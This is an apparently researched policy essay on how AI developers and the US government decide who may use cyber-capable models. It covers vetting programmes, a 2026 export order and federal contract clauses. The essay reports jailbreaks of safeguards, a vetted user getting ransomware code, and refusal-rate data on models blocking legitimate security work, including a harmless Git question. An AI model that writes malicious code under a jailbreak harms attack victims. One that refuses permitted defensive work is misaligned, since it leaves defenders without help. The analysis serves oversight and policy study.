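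Under the fourth clause, the customer is responsible for everything that happens on its approved accounts and keys. It may not share them with third parties, and it needs OpenAI's written consent to share or sell the capabilities they unlock. If it knows or reasonably suspects that someone has used them without authorisation, or for an unapproved purpose, it must notify OpenAI immediately. The bank's security contractor would therefore have to report an insider who used the model on a target nobody had assigned, but only if it noticed or suspected the misuse. The clause does not require the contractor to compare its logs with its assignments.

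The fifth clause lets OpenAI suspend or end access without a refund, ask for more documents, or add new conditions, all at its sole discretion.

The sixth is an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. If a use of the customer's credentials breaches the addendum and OpenAI has to pay a third party as a result, the customer must cover the cost, including reasonable legal fees. The usual cap on the customer's liability does not apply. Government bodies that cannot legally give indemnities are exempt. Suppose the contractor stores its key carelessly, and a thief steals it and uses it to break into a hospital. If the hospital sued OpenAI and won, the contractor could owe the entire sum. This gives a company with assets a strong reason to protect its keys. However, the hospital would first have to trace the attack to an OpenAI model, which victims can rarely do.

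The government variant allows less than the ordinary terms. Approved users may do only authorised defensive work for an approved government mission, government systems or infrastructure the government has designated as protected. OpenAI rules out offensive operations, resale, general corporate security and building the model into commercial products. A contractor may use this access for the approved government work but not for its other clients.

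OpenAI now offers two tiers, Daybreak Blue for everyday defence and Daybreak Red for penetration testing and exploit development. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI's newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards in Blue and refuse less only in Red. A contract or purchase does not guarantee access to either tier, and neither tier includes zero data retention by default. Customers may test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission, but they may not use the access in anything their own customers operate. Companies that want to do that must go through a separate scheme, which OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes as a way for approved partners to bring the models into security products, managed services and work with clients.

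GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced in November, requires another approval on top of Red. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first restricted it to a small number of approved customers. Customers using the API must list in advance the network addresses they will send requests from, so a thief who copied a customer's key would also have to send requests through that customer's network. OpenAI also trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to the company's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

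Individuals face a check that companies do not. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government identity document, know-your-customer checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Since the autumn, individuals have also needed a physical security key. When someone registers a new key, OpenAI verifies signed information from it about its model, and OpenAI can withdraw approval if the account no longer has a qualifying key. A machine can verify this requirement continuously, but it cannot do the same for a company's statement that it has run background checks on its staff. *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI's current application form, states that OpenAI does not expect the measures to prevent all misuse and relies on them only in combination with other safeguards.

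### Google's Fairwind Program

Google launched its equivalent in September. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports that the program has more than 650 partners and gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and the companies behind widely used technology. Partners get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber with CodeMender, Google's harness for finding and repairing flaws, so they do not have to build their own.

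Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each organisation's security history and record of ethical operations. Partners must use phishing-resistant authentication, may give access only to their internal security, incident response or penetration testing teams, and may not share or resell it. They must also track which employees have access and how they use it, which OpenAI's addendum does not require. Google publishes less about how it chooses partners. Applicants go through their Google Cloud account team, and Google replies to those who meet its criteria, but it does not list the documents that would satisfy them. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted in July that Google had published no selection criteria for the programme's earlier model.

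### A small testing firm applies

Suppose the bank's security contractor, an eight-person firm that has traded for three years, wants Red Team Access from Anthropic. A testing firm can qualify with a single credential in its own name, such as accreditation from CREST, an industry body, or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. This firm has no such credential, so it must supply everything Anthropic asks of smaller firms. The firm's administrator submits the application. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, someone who verifies an organisation must also show a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A company called Persona collects and holds both.

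| What the firm submits | Who else could confirm it | What rests on the firm's word |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name, address and a business registration at least one year old | The company register | That the registered company really does this work |
| The applicant's identity document and selfie | Persona | That the applicant may act for the firm |
| Public information about its testing services | Anyone can read it, but the firm wrote it | Its accuracy |
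| Offensive security certifications for at least two testers | The bodies that issued them | That these testers do the firm's work |
| A redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months | The client, if the firm names it | Whatever the firm has blacked out |
| Statements that it replaces keys weekly and uses company-domain accounts | Anthropic, from its own systems | Little |
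| Statements about phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, outbound network limits and background checks | An auditor, if anyone sent one | Nearly everything |

The items that an outsider can confirm mainly show that the firm exists and employs trained people. Checking them would expose a criminal who had invented a company last month, but it would be less effective against the Changsha group in Anthropic's misuse cases, whose members had found previously unknown flaws in a real security product. A CVE credit lets a testing firm skip the longer list, although it is good evidence of skill but weak evidence of honesty. If the group had registered a firm and reported one of those flaws, the firm might have earned that credit.

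Anthropic takes on trust most of the controls that would limit the damage if an approved firm were careless. It asks the firm to attest that it has them, and the reliability of that statement depends on whether someone later checks it. Anthropic also asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but its evidence list for testing firms doesn't include this. The contract or client reference covers one past job, so it doesn't show whether the target of a future test has agreed to it.

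Approval for Red Team Access would not by itself let the firm work for the bank, because the firm does not own the bank's systems. The firm also needs approval for a managed service. For that, it must explain who operates the model and what clients receive, and name a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access in two weeks and on a managed service in about one week. If Anthropic met both targets, the firm could begin in roughly three weeks, but Red Team reviews are running late. In the meantime, the firm can have Defense Access if it qualifies, which covers checking vulnerabilities in its own systems but not penetration testing.

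### What the programmes cost defenders

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced security requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. Out of every 200 requests, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 3 and the Daybreak Blue version completed 4, so Blue approval barely helps defenders with this kind of work. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model, completed about 115, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only in Red, completed 190.

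These figures overstate the burden on defenders in general, because OpenAI filled the test with requests that Blue is not meant to serve, and most security work is more routine. A model can also complete a request without doing it well. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the stricter GPT-5.6 Sol on another OpenAI test, which scored how well models find and report vulnerabilities. OpenAI believes this was partly because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes too short. But a specialised model can help a lot when it suits the job. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, which helped AISI build its Zero Energy range, told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber had needed less than a day for work that earlier models had failed to do over weeks of on-and-off attempts.

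How much a block harms a defender also depends on what other models are available, as uplift does for an attacker. If an open-weight model is nearly as good, a tester can switch to it and lose little, but an attacker can switch too, so the block does little to stop them. Refusals may still hinder the tester more, because an attacker may spend an evening trying jailbreaks, while an honest firm that wants to keep its account will probably stop at the first refusal.

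In April, Helton, who does red team work, asked Claude Code about new configuration options in Git, a tool that most programmers use. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request as harmful cyber content, and the error message included a suggestion to switch to an older model if the refusals continued. Helton applied to the Cyber Verification Program and was approved within days. He then found that Claude would write ransomware for him, although the approval was supposed to exclude it, and concluded that the vetting "wasn't exactly robust". This was one person's trial of the programme's first version, which Anthropic has since replaced. It still shows that a programme can delay an honest user over a harmless question and then restrict them very little once they are approved.

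Developers reply that they are narrowing the blocks and offering other ways to get the benefit. Since August, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their own code without joining any programme, because they receive findings and suggested patches but never prompt the model. This helps companies that want to repair their software, but not penetration testers, who need to direct the attack.

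Small and foreign defenders have more reason to complain. Glasswing began with some of the world's largest technology companies. Individuals cannot apply for the top tiers at Anthropic or OpenAI, and a testing firm without an established credential must provide the most evidence. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risks that someone could divert the capabilities or that an authority could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A hospital's security team could fail because it is in a country that Anthropic regards as risky. The concern about compelled access is still reasonable, since a government that can order a company to share its access could use the model through that company.

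The companies have responded mainly with money and free services. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months. Local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register their interest. Anthropic offers open-source projects free security scans from its strongest models and sends engineers to organisations that protect power grids and water systems. Subsidies lower the price of access but do not shorten the vetting, and a discount doesn't help a community bank that can't pass the checks. Access is easier to get for defensive work. Anthropic sets no default cap on users in its Defense tier, accepts individuals and aims to decide on applications in two days.

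Another question is who should make these choices. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that selective access creates a new centre of power in cybersecurity, because AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities. Access is also a commercial advantage. Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks can build OpenAI's cyber models into what they sell, while a small competitor has to wait for approval. AI companies also make mistakes. OpenAI recently corrected a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and told their holders to apply again.

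In the companies' defence, if only some customers can have the model, somebody has to choose them. A developer can see how customers use its models and quickly withdraw access when it finds misuse. An applicant rejected by one company can try the other two programmes. Anthropic publishes detailed evidence requirements, so a rejected firm can work out what it lacks and reapply after seven days. OpenAI may offer another attempt to an individual who fails verification, but its support staff cannot overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it, so an honest researcher who fails does not know what to correct.

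## Can a government decide who may buy access?

In June 2026 the US government overruled a developer's choice of customers for 18 days. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to let any foreign national use either version without a licence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of US export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

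### The letter of 12 June

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no specific details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, and PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that it faced a threat of prosecution.

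For export purposes, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Giving controlled technology to such a person inside the United States counts as an export to their home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. If the bank's tester were a Canadian on a temporary work visa, on the government's reading her use of the model in New York would be an export to Canada and require a license. The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

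Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A single account may belong to a company with staff from thirty countries. Greenberg Traurig notes that customers had also built the models into internal tools, autonomous agents and other systems that pass text along automatically. To block only the users the letter covered, Anthropic would have needed the bank's security contractor to check its staff, the product builder to check the contractor, and so on up the chain. The companies could not have set up those checks in 90 minutes. A government that wants to sort end users by nationality, or any other trait, has to give every company in the chain time to build the check.

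Commerce relaxed the order in stages.

| Date | Mythos 5 (fewer safeguards) | Fable 5 (strong safeguards) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Selected Glasswing partners | General public |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | About 100 approved organisations | Nobody |
| 1 July | Approved US organisations, with other partners to follow | General public worldwide |

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex. There were about 100 of them, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the organisations and of Anthropic (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s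 Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models.

The version with fewer safeguards therefore became available again first. By 26 June the government was relying on vetted organisations, as the developers' access programmes do, and had dropped nationality as a criterion within them. A Canadian working for an approved power company could use Mythos 5 again, while an American at home could not use Fable. This policy makes more sense than the one in the first letter, because an employer can supervise its staff and nationality is a poor guide to what someone will do with an exploit. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how the government chose the organisations.

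In return, Anthropic made promises about its own conduct. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, at the price of more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. The company also made four broader commitments to the government, some of them extensions of existing work:

- For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers.
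- It will promptly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will supply dedicated teams and computing power for joint security research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

None of these is a condition on customers. The order concerned who could use the models, but the resulting agreement covered how the seller would test and repair them.

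### How much uplift did the order remove?

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Accounts differ on how serious the problem was. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), drawing on press reports, says senior officials were warned that the method gave access to unrestricted capabilities, such as finding zero-day vulnerabilities and writing working exploits. Anthropic's statement on the night of the order mentioned only a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic later added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

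Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same work. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. For these tasks, a jailbroken Fable gave an attacker no uplift over weaker models. A foreign attacker who lost access to Fable could have turned to Kimi, which the Commerce Department had no power to switch off.

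Anthropic had an interest in this result, and its post does not describe how much guidance the weaker models received. The comparison also covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained. Fable and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, so a method that removed Fable's safeguards more generally would have exposed capabilities that Kimi lacked. Anthropic considers the reported method too narrow for that. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's technical staff were less worried about Fable than the letter implied, though they may have reached that view only after the letter.

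On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department for the missing evidence. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks the right questions for estimating uplift: whether the capability was unique to one model, whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, also had it, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard.

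A selective ban would also have missed many of the attackers that Anthropic has caught. The French-speaking activist and the ShinyHunters affiliates would have passed as American with a key stolen from an American company. The global shutdown kept people with stolen keys from using Fable and Mythos, but only because it cut off all users.

### Is access to a model an export?

Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software and technology go abroad. The department usually publishes rules listing what it controls. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and, as Lawfare explains, avoids the delay of public notice and comment. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

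Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern.

Both grounds require an export, and it is hard to say what a Fable user receives that would count as one. The user sends a prompt and gets text back, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The deemed export rules also exclude object code, the form of a program that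 a computer runs but a person can't readily read. Mayer Brown adds that BIS concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau lacked it.

Commerce's best reply is that access does give away some of the underlying technology if a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, a process called distillation. The distillation case in Anthropic's misuse report shows that this risk is real. But the Harvard essay points out that engineers can also recover source code from object code, with difficulty, and the rules still don't treat sharing object code as a release.

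The essay also discusses a suggestion by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein that an individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. This would tie the restriction to dangerous outputs, and nobody disputes that users receive those. However, Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models regardless of what users asked, and it did not name any controlled item that the answers might help to build.

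The order's scope was also a problem, because the military intelligence regulation applies to specific countries, while the letter applied to every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on that concern. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce withdrew it a week later.

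The members of Congress also asked whether the department had followed the 2018 Act's interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

On balance, the case against treating access as an export looks stronger, especially for foreigners already in the United States. But Lawfare found the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face, and that is enough to make a company comply when it has 90 minutes to respond. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same day. The government could therefore control who had access to the models for more than two weeks without first having to show a judge that it had the power to do so.

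### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an order that describes a less coercive way to choose customers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs federal agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

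The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together select these partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although press reports often described this as a 30-day review before public release. The order does not specify how long the partners can have the model before everyone else does.

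Selecting trusted partners is a demand test in which the government helps judge the customer. The order does not define "trusted partners" or list any criteria, so a hospital that wants to qualify cannot tell what it must prove. Another provision could help such a hospital. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to facilitate access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Developers have found these small defenders the hardest to serve through their own programmes.

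The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold, because the benchmark is classified. Foreign developers have another reason to hesitate, since they would be handing an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

Participation is voluntary, and the order provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models. Ten days later, Commerce required Anthropic to get a licence. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the disclaimer and the licence requirement "a stark contradiction". That is right in practice, but legally the disclaimer only prevents agencies from citing that section as authority for a licensing scheme. Another clause preserves whatever powers they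 have under other laws. Commerce relied on export law, so the disclaimer gave Anthropic little protection.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the same day that Commerce partly restored Mythos. It had planned to release them openly, but at the government's request it began with a preview for a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. According to Nextgov, the company did not want such reviews to become the long-term default but considered a short preview the best path to wider availability. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress.

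No law required OpenAI to agree. The Center for American Progress argues that the company had seen what happened to Anthropic, and that the export controls are an implicit threat to every later developer. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cooperate with a government that buys its products, so its compliance doesn't prove that it felt threatened. But a request is hard to refuse when it comes from officials who have just shut down a competitor's best model.

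Trusted partners had less than two weeks with the model before the government cleared the wider launch. That is enough time for defenders to scan their most important code, but often not to repair what they find. It is also short compared with the lag between leading open-weight models and closed ones, which AISI estimated at four to seven months in July. A longer preview could give defenders more of that time, but everyone the government and OpenAI had not chosen would wait longer for the model.

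The administration finished the voluntary framework around 1 August and decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended the White House briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), a covered model is a closed-source one with "state of the art" capabilities and "national security risks", but the text doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their employees' access to it and log in detail who used it.

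The framework excludes open models and explicitly disclaims any restriction on them after release. This exclusion matters more for attackers than any choice of trusted partners, because the framework can delay their access to the best closed models, but they can still download the most capable open model available.

Secrecy makes the framework hard to follow even for the companies inside it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that officials showed companies the final text in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies were essentially relying on memory. The text had no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release. Companies that were not at the meetings knew even less, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports concern that they might stay out of a scheme they knew too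 little about. It was also unclear whether allied governments could be trusted partners. When Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) asked, the EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September for the text of the Trump administration's framework for AI model release, its participants' names and its legal authority, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused to produce key documents, despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September. The administration's letter of 30 October withheld all 30 records, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30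 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that they include a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". This document appears to contain the rules by which the US government helps to choose the first users of the most capable models.

The administration has been more open about a separate agreement with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. These pledges are also voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They concern the developers' conduct and don't settle who may buy a model.

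### Other legal tools

Sanctions avoid part of the argument about exports because they can apply to services. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control already bars companies from providing certain cloud-based services to Russia. Sanctions suit a customer or country that the government can name, such as a known hacking group. They are less useful against an unknown person using a false name, and they could not easily have supported the June order, which covered allies as well as adversaries. Another obstacle, identified in the Harvard essay, is that the emergency powers law behind many sanctions exempts "informational materials" to protect the flow of books, films and similar works across borders, and a model's answers arguably qualify.

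End-user controls are the narrower form of export control. Commerce can require a licence only for particular buyers or purposes, rather than for all foreigners, and the military intelligence rule in the June letter normally works this way. A control aimed at Russian intelligence would fit the threat better than a worldwide ban. But someone would have to identify which customers work for Russian intelligence, and the suspected Midnight Blizzard operators in Anthropic's report did not reveal who they were. The same doubt about whether API access is an export would also apply to these controls.

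The US government has considered requiring companies to do more to identify their customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American companies renting out computing infrastructure verify the identity of their foreign customers and require their foreign resellers to do the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The proposal drew on an order President Trump signed in January 2021 and on President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The Biden administration never issued a final rule, and Trump revoked the 2023 order when he returned to office in January 2025. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order, which called for the identity checks.

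The proposal covered services that let customers run software they choose. It would have applied to a foreigner who rented servers to run an open-weight model, a case that developers' own checks miss. It probably would not have covered a company that only sold answers from its own model. The check would not have stopped thieves who broke into a legitimate company's cloud account, because the provider had already verified the real owner.

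Criminal law applies to everyone, whichever model they use and however they got it. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, wire fraud and computer crime. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that the order creates no new criminal liability. Prosecution usually comes after the harm and seldom reaches attackers whose own governments protect them.

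These laws are also a weak means of enforcing the terms of an access programme. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court held that his improper purpose did not make the search a crime under the main federal computer crime statute. By the same reasoning, an approved tester who used Mythos on an unauthorised target would probably not commit a crime against Anthropic merely by breaking its terms, though breaking into the target would still be a crime. An applicant who obtained access with someone else's identity could face fraud charges.

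### Authority and fairness

Supporters of the June order emphasise speed. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if officials believe a jailbreak could give hostile foreigners serious cyber capabilities, the conservative response is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. A new rule with public comment takes months, and an attacker could do the damage in that time. Some critics accept part of this argument. The Center for American Progress allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and Anthropic believes that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

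The argument from speed supports a short pause better than it supports the order that followed. Anthropic was already cooperating with several agencies on testing, and officials could have asked it to pause Fable while CAISI examined the Amazon report. House members asked in their letter whether anyone made that request. Speed also doesn't explain why the order included Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, when the Amazon report concerned Fable's safeguards.

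Critics object most to the lack of any standard. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because the government acted after the release, without formal testing or agreed thresholds. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary order in effect created involuntary pre-approval, and cites Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Anthropic says that if every developer had to recall a product over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially halt, because all developers' safeguards have such weaknesses. Officials could at least cite Anthropic's draft scale of jailbreak severity.

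Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell a security decision from a political one. The administration was already in court over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk", which the company describes as retaliation for its refusal to relax limits on military uses. A judge had temporarily blocked parts of that designation in March. This does not show that the June order was retaliation, and OpenAI, which had no such dispute, also had to delay a release. But the government could have answered the suspicion of retaliation by publishing its evidence.

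A secret list of trusted partners raises similar doubts about how customers are chosen. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives only one political party early access. A more ordinary danger is that well-connected companies get on the list first. Just Security cites the law firm A&O Shearman's advice that clients engage "proactively" with agencies to position themselves for trusted partner status. Large banks can hire a law firm to help with that, but a community bank probably can't. Developers outside the framework have a similar complaint. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' warnings that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race.

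The clearest harm was to defenders. Those affected included the NSA, which was using the latest version of Mythos, and Axios reports that the loss of access weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. The partial restoration on 26 June favoured American organisations, although foreign hospitals and power grids run much of the same software. The extent of the damage is unknown because nobody has published a count of the flaws left unrepaired during those 18 days. But the risk of losing access is a lasting concern for any country whose defenders depend on American models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that control over access leaves most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little say. It adds that attention to the most advanced models may distract from basic measures such as sound authentication.

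Several critics want Congress to grant this power explicitly and limit it. The Center for American Progress proposes a clear, temporary authority to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. Anthropic asks for a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Both proposals mainly protect developers and the public from arbitrary orders. Customers would need their own protections, such as published criteria for trusted partners, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. Executive Order 14409 provides none of these and expressly creates no right enforceable against the government, so a hospital that officials leave off the list cannot use the order to challenge them.

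## What should a government demand of the AI it buys?

A government can refuse to buy an AI product unless the seller accepts certain terms. It needs no new statute, because a company that wants the contract has to agree to the terms. Purchasing is therefore a gentler tool than the June export order, which bound a company without its consent. If the seller breaks a term, the government can penalize it by no longer using the product, ending the contract or placing its next order elsewhere.

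If a ministry's testers find a jailbreak, the seller must fix the model for all its customers to stop attackers from using it. If the seller instead builds a better guarded version for the government, attackers can still use the jailbreak on the ordinary one. The contract can specify which fix the ministry wants, but a small buyer may not get it, and a company with plenty of other customers can turn down the business.

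### What the American clause requires

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the US government, put a standard AI clause (552.239-7001) into force on 19 October 2026. It used a class deviation, which is a departure from its own purchasing regulation. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that the deviation works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Officials can also choose to add the clause to existing contracts. GSA took about seven months to go from its March draft to the final text, with two rounds of public comment and no vote in Congress.

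The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for AI capabilities in general. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the narrower final version applies when the government buys a large language model, chatbot, agent or similar product, the model is a material feature of that product, and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. The clause does not apply if the contractor uses the model only in its own internal systems.

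That exception matters for offensive misuse. If an agency hires a security contractor to test its network, the contractor's staff might write the exploits using a model with few safeguards. The clause would probably not apply unless the contracting officer decided otherwise, because the agency is buying a test and does not use the model itself, though it would apply to a chatbot that the agency bought to summarise letters.

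Where the clause applies, the contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation. The June draft was stricter and required contractors to report any known failure to follow the clause by anyone in the supply chain (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Both versions cover only violations of the clause, such as a supplier training its model on an agency's prompts. If a criminal tricked the agency's chatbot into writing malware and used the malware against a hospital, the contractor might have complied fully with the clause and have nothing to report.

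The contractor must also use best efforts to vet and oversee its subcontractors. It demonstrates compliance with records of its own checks, attestations (signed statements from subcontractors) and flow-down terms (contract terms that each supplier passes on to its own suppliers). Letson and colleagues warned that the attestation route in the June draft relied heavily on the accuracy of third parties' statements. An agency could receive many signed statements but no test results.

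The June draft had separate flow-down terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. The final clause drops those roles and applies to subcontractors that handle government data and help to design, develop, deploy or run the model. Nvidia had argued for this during the comment period, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That rule is sensible for keeping secrets, but who developed the model matters a good deal for misuse. If a contractor downloads an open-weight model and runs it on an agency's servers, the developer never handles the agency's data, so the clause places no duty on the developer, even though its training shaped what the model will refuse.

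### How close the clause comes to a misuse test

GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the notice that introduced the June draft, gives its subject as the "basic safeguarding of data", and the final clause keeps that purpose. Neither Will nor Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, describes any requirement to test whether a product would help someone attack a third party. But an agency could build such a test on several of the terms they describe.

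| Term in the final clause | What the agency gets | What it would still need for a misuse test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated assessments | A right to test the model for bias, truthfulness, "safety" and other factors it chooses | A list of attack tasks, a method and a pass mark |
| Notice of changes | A warning within seven days after the contractor identifies a material change that weakens the model's guardrails | A measurement of the guardrails before the change |
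| Access to a successor model | At least 30 days to try a major new version and 15 for a minor one, if the contractor can arrange it with reasonable efforts | Its own tests, ready to run |
| Records of agents' actions | A summary of recorded steps and an administrative audit trail | Someone to search them for attacks |
| Suspension | A right to stop using the model at any time | A duty on the seller to repair the model for other customers |

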